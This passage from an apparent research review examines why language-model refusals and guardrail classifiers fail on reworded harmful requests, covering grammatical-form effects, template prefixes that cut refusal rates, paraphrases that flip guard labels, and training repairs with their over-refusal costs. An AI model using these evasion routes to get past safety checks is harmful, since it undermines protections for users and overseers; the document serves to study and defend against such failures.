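A model could fail on a reworded request because it no longer registers the harm, or because it registers the harm and answers anyway. To find out which, Klerings and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. They averaged the internal states for harmful commands and for harmless ones, which gave two reference vectors, μ_harmful and μ_harmless. The probe scores a new prompt with internal state h as

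s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless),

averaged over the model's layers, and labels it harmful if s is at least zero. Although the reference vectors came only from commands, the probe was right about 70% of the time in every form. The researchers conclude that the models still represent the harm and that something else prevents the refusal.

That conclusion rests on a weak probe. Guessing would score 50%, and each test used only about 60 prompts per form, so sampling error is around six points. The probe could also be detecting topic words that stay the same when the grammar changes. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested a similar probe on reworded prompts in 15 models. They measured how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one, which would happen half the time by chance. The typical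 figure was 65% for the probe and 75% for a classifier that was trained on the same examples but only counted words and word pairs.

### A feature that tracks commands

The evidence that grammatical form affects refusal is stronger, because Klerings and colleagues changed a model's internal state directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the internal state into many features, most of them inactive for any given text. In the early layers of Gemma-2 2B, they looked for features that were more active in commands than in conditionals and that would strengthen the model's internal signal for refusal. The feature they studied most closely was automatically labelled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

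Gemma had complied with 97 of the harmful prompts that weren't commands. When the researchers strengthened this feature without changing the text, the model refused all 97. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount produced refusals only 18% of the time on average. Strengthening features related to instructions made Qwen-2.5 7B refuse 97% of such prompts and Llama-3.1 8B refuse 98%.

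The random features show that an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough to produce the effect. But the researchers chose the command feature partly because it promoted refusal, and tuned its strength for that purpose. A stricter control would use features that promote refusal equally well but have nothing to do with grammar.

Weakening the feature had much less effect. Gemma then answered 23 of 100 harmful commands it had previously refused, but only 8 of the answers were harmful. Strengthening the feature also made Gemma refuse harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones, including about 55% of those it had previously answered. Grammatical form therefore seems to add to the signal from harmful content without replacing it. In a separate test, three models refused almost none of 60 everyday commands, so the command form alone doesn't trigger a refusal.

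Klerings and colleagues looked for the source of this link in the post-training data for Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3. They classified the last sentence of each prompt as a command or a question, and found that 59% to 87% were commands, depending on the dataset and training stage. This fits their explanation, but two findings fit less well. The safety examples for Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 had a more even mix of forms than the rest of the data, and Apertus 8B had the largest rise in harmful answers even though its first training stage had the lowest share of commands. Counting commands can't show that they caused the problem, so the researchers also ran a training experiment.

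### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Models can also associate a sentence pattern with a subject area. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) defined a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, noun. They trained OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas and gave each kind of fact its own pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the pattern it had learned for them, but only 40% in a pattern from another area. It still scored 93% when antonyms changed the sentence's meaning but not its pattern.

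Shaib and colleagues then tested whether such associations affect refusals. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When they put a template from an unrelated training task in front of each request, the model refused 2.5%. Templates from maths tasks sometimes lowered the refusal rate and sometimes raised it, to as much as 79%.

Sentence structure explains only part of this. Versions of the first template with the same pattern but different words gave refusal rates between 20% and 36%, so wording also mattered a great deal. The templates added text to a request without changing the request's own structure. That makes them a sentence-level attack but not a syntactic rewrite, so the results don't show what happens when someone restructures the request itself.

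### Guardrails that respond to wording

Many services add a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens requests or answers. It helps most if it catches the requests that the main model would wrongly answer. Karne (2026) tested this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* with 647 harmful requests, each worded at three levels of directness. Language models checked that all three versions had the same intent, and people confirmed this on a sample. The main model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the least direct.

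Four guardrail classifiers each caught fewer requests when the wording was indirect rather than blunt. With each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest drop, from 76% to 59%. Gemma refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one, and the guardrails each missed between 153 and 321 of these. Combining two monitors hardly improved detection at the same false-alarm rate, because they tended to miss the same requests.

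Karne also found that Gemma's internal reading of harm fell sharply as the wording softened, which seems to contradict the stable probe accuracy that Klerings and colleagues found. The results could both hold, because a probe's accuracy wouldn't change until the reading crossed the line between harmful and harmless. Karne also set out to vary directness, whereas Klerings and colleagues set out to vary grammar. But if indirect wording does weaken the reading of harm, some of the failures begin before the decision to refuse.

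Karne's steering experiment has a better control than the command-feature experiment. He measured how the internal state of a guardrail, Qwen3Guard, changed between indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests. He then added that change to Qwen3Guard's internal state as it processed indirect harmful requests that Gemma had answered. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 96%, although the text was the same and the change had been measured only on harmless requests. Adding a random direction instead left the share almost unchanged.

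Guardrails that check answers have a similar weakness. Pinneri and Louizos looked at responses that six guard models had confidently called unsafe. Before any robustness training, at least one paraphrase changed the label for between 36% and 75% of them. Several rates are round figures, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that the groups were small. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a filter that looks for fixed phrases. Paraphrasing lowered its blocking rate by 15 points for one category of attack and 25 for another. Such a drop is expected with phrase matching and is little evidence about trained classifiers.

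Guardrails are less sensitive to rewording when they have something other than the wording to judge. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, studied guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. They reworded the user's instruction in English but gave the guard the same proposed action each time, which made the test easier than judging a reworded request alone. When general-purpose models acted as guards, rewording changed their verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than altering a few spaces did.

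### Repairing refusals with varied forms

To test whether training data makes refusals depend on grammatical form, Klerings and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B from its base model, which had no safety training. One version was trained without safety examples, one with safety examples phrased only as commands, and one with safety examples in a mixture of forms. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

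| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun-based | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Safety training on commands alone barely protected the model against conditionals. Results from the model trained this way also help to explain the past-tense finding. Turning a command into a present-tense question raised the model's compliance rate from 0% to 38%, and using the past tense added another 20 points, for a total of 58%. About two thirds of the rise therefore came from the question form and one third from the tense.

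Mixing the forms cut harmful compliance with conditionals from 85% to 8%, with little change in general abilities. Klerings and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the worst case, but the worst form after the repair is the plain command, at 23%. The success rate of an attacker who can choose any one form therefore falls from 85% to 23%, a smaller drop but still a large one. An attacker who tries all eight forms could do better than 23%, depending on how much the successes overlap.

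For ordinary misuse, the mixed version's higher failure rate on commands could outweigh its gains on the other forms. If commands make up more than about 62% of harmful requests and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven forms, the mixed version fails on more requests than the version trained only on commands.

The rise may be avoidable. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the mixed version was trained on fewer refusals of commands, while most of its other training examples were commands with helpful answers. A developer could keep all the original refusals and add refusals of requests in the other forms, though this experiment didn't test that.

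The low rates for the other forms may also come with unnecessary refusals. The researchers varied the form of the safety examples but not of the ordinary ones, so the model may have learned to refuse requests because their form is unusual. Karne's guardrail learned this kind of shortcut when Qwen3Guard was trained on harmful requests at all three levels of directness. Its detection of indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 98%, but it then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. When Karne added harmless requests at the same three levels, false alarms fell to 1.1% and detection was still 89%. Klerings and colleagues do not report a comparable rate of unnecessary refusals for their three versions.

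Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same trade-off when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the refusal rate for borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 2%, the attack's success rate was 24% and the refusal rate for borderline requests was 6%.

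The experiment by Klerings and colleagues was also small. They adjusted a limited set of weights in a single 8-billion-parameter model, used a tenth of the usual dataset, and cut the share of safety examples from 10% to 1%. They left out the later stages of post-training, which sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the gap between forms in other models. With 100 test requests, the difference between 0% and 23% is too large to be chance, but the difference between 8% and 13% could be chance. The test forms were also the ones used in training. As with classifiers trained on rewrites, testing whether the protection extends to other forms would require forms held out of training. The researchers present the experiment as evidence about the cause rather than as a finished repair.

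Protection may extend to new styles. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) studies models that become less safe when a developer trains them further on texts in a particular style, such as poems. It reports that adding safety examples in the same style preserved refusals, including in styles absent from the training. Style covers vocabulary and layout as well as syntax, so the result may not apply to grammatical forms.

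Another approach is to make refusal depend more directly on harm. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models so that the internal signals for harm and refusal rise together, both as the model reads a request and as it writes an answer. Including the answer matters because some attacks hide the harm in the request, but the harm signal returns once the model starts writing harmful text. Across four attacks, this training cut the average success rate in two models to less than a quarter of its original level, without increasing unnecessary refusals. The attacks included persuasive rewriting and disguised requests, but the study didn't compare grammatical forms.
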